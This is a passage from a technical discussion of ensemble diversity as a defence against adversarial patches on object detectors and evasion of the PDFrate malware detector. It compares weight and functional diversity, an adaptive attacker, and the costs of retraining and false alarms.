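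The detectors can differ in two ways. For weight diversity, training penalises correlation between the detectors' weights. For functional diversity, each detector receives images whose pixels are shuffled within four-by-four blocks, in its own order, and learns to find objects in them. The patch in this test was made to fool the original detector. Accuracy is mean average precision on unaltered images.

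| Version | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70.5% | 0.562 |
| Weight diversity only | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Functional diversity only | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

Functional diversity reduced the attack's success rate more than weight diversity did, which fits the earlier finding that networks with very different weights can make similar predictions. Weight diversity alone multiplied the success rate by 0.87 and functional diversity alone by 0.71. Combining them lowered the rate below the about 43% expected if the two effects were independent.

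Weight diversity and functional diversity are both outside the three sources compared here. Weight diversity resembles the diversity that new seeds produce, but it comes from a training penalty. Functional diversity changes each member's input, so it is closer to using random feature subsets than to using a different architecture.

The loss of accuracy came partly from the combining rule, which kept every object that any detector found. Wu and colleagues reduced this loss by using disagreement as a signal, which, unlike PDFrate's warning, needs no human reviewer. A patch rarely hides a sign from all ten detectors, so their scores for an attacked sign vary widely, while their scores for false detections vary less. The system therefore keeps a weak detection only if it is among the ten with the most disagreement, and merges the result with the original detector's output. Accuracy recovered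 to 0.541 and attack success stayed at 19.5%.

Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how AdROD generates detectors but not the random noise it will use. This is realistic because the attacker has to print the patch before the car arrives. The best patch succeeded 25.7% of the time. When patches were optimised against ten generated detectors instead of two, their success rate fell to between 15% and 18%, below the 19.5% for a patch made without any knowledge of the defence. These patches also worked poorly on the undefended detector. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that the ensemble is hard to attack, but the optimisation could also have failed to find strong patches, as in the BIM tests of Strauss and colleagues.

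### Choosing a source for a security detector

Attackers are limited in what they can change, so the choice of features is the first thing to consider. The attacks on PDFrate could add decoy content but couldn't remove the malicious part, and Smutz and Stavrou note that changing one feature often changed others, which made a close imitation harder. An ensemble benefits if some members depend on features that the attacker can't easily alter. Different designs can provide such members if they also use different features, but new seeds and bootstrap samples can't.

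Security detectors also need frequent retraining. PDFrate marked 200 of 10,000 new files as uncertain or malicious, and Smutz and Stavrou added those 200 to its smaller training set with correct labels. The number of harmless files marked uncertain in the separate test fell from 1,611 to 209. Adding all 10,000 files lowered it to 182 but required fifty times as many labels.

Bagging has a weakness when a detector is retrained for a new attack. The developer may have only one labelled example of the attack, and more than a third of bagged members would typically never train on it. Members that differ only in seed or architecture all train on it. However, a mixed-architecture ensemble needs separate maintenance for each architecture, while new seeds or new samples need only another run of the same program.

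Sources of diversity that make members disagree about ordinary files can cause false alarms. A few dissenting members do not change the result of a majority vote, but if disagreement triggers a review, someone has to check every harmless file that splits the vote. On PDFrate's network, an extra 0.3% of harmless files would have meant about 300 more reviews, compared with 273 malicious files in all. On ordinary photographs, members with different architectures disagreed more than members with different seeds. If the same is true of files, a detector that uses disagreement as a warning may be better off with members that are more alike, provided that they still disagree under attack.
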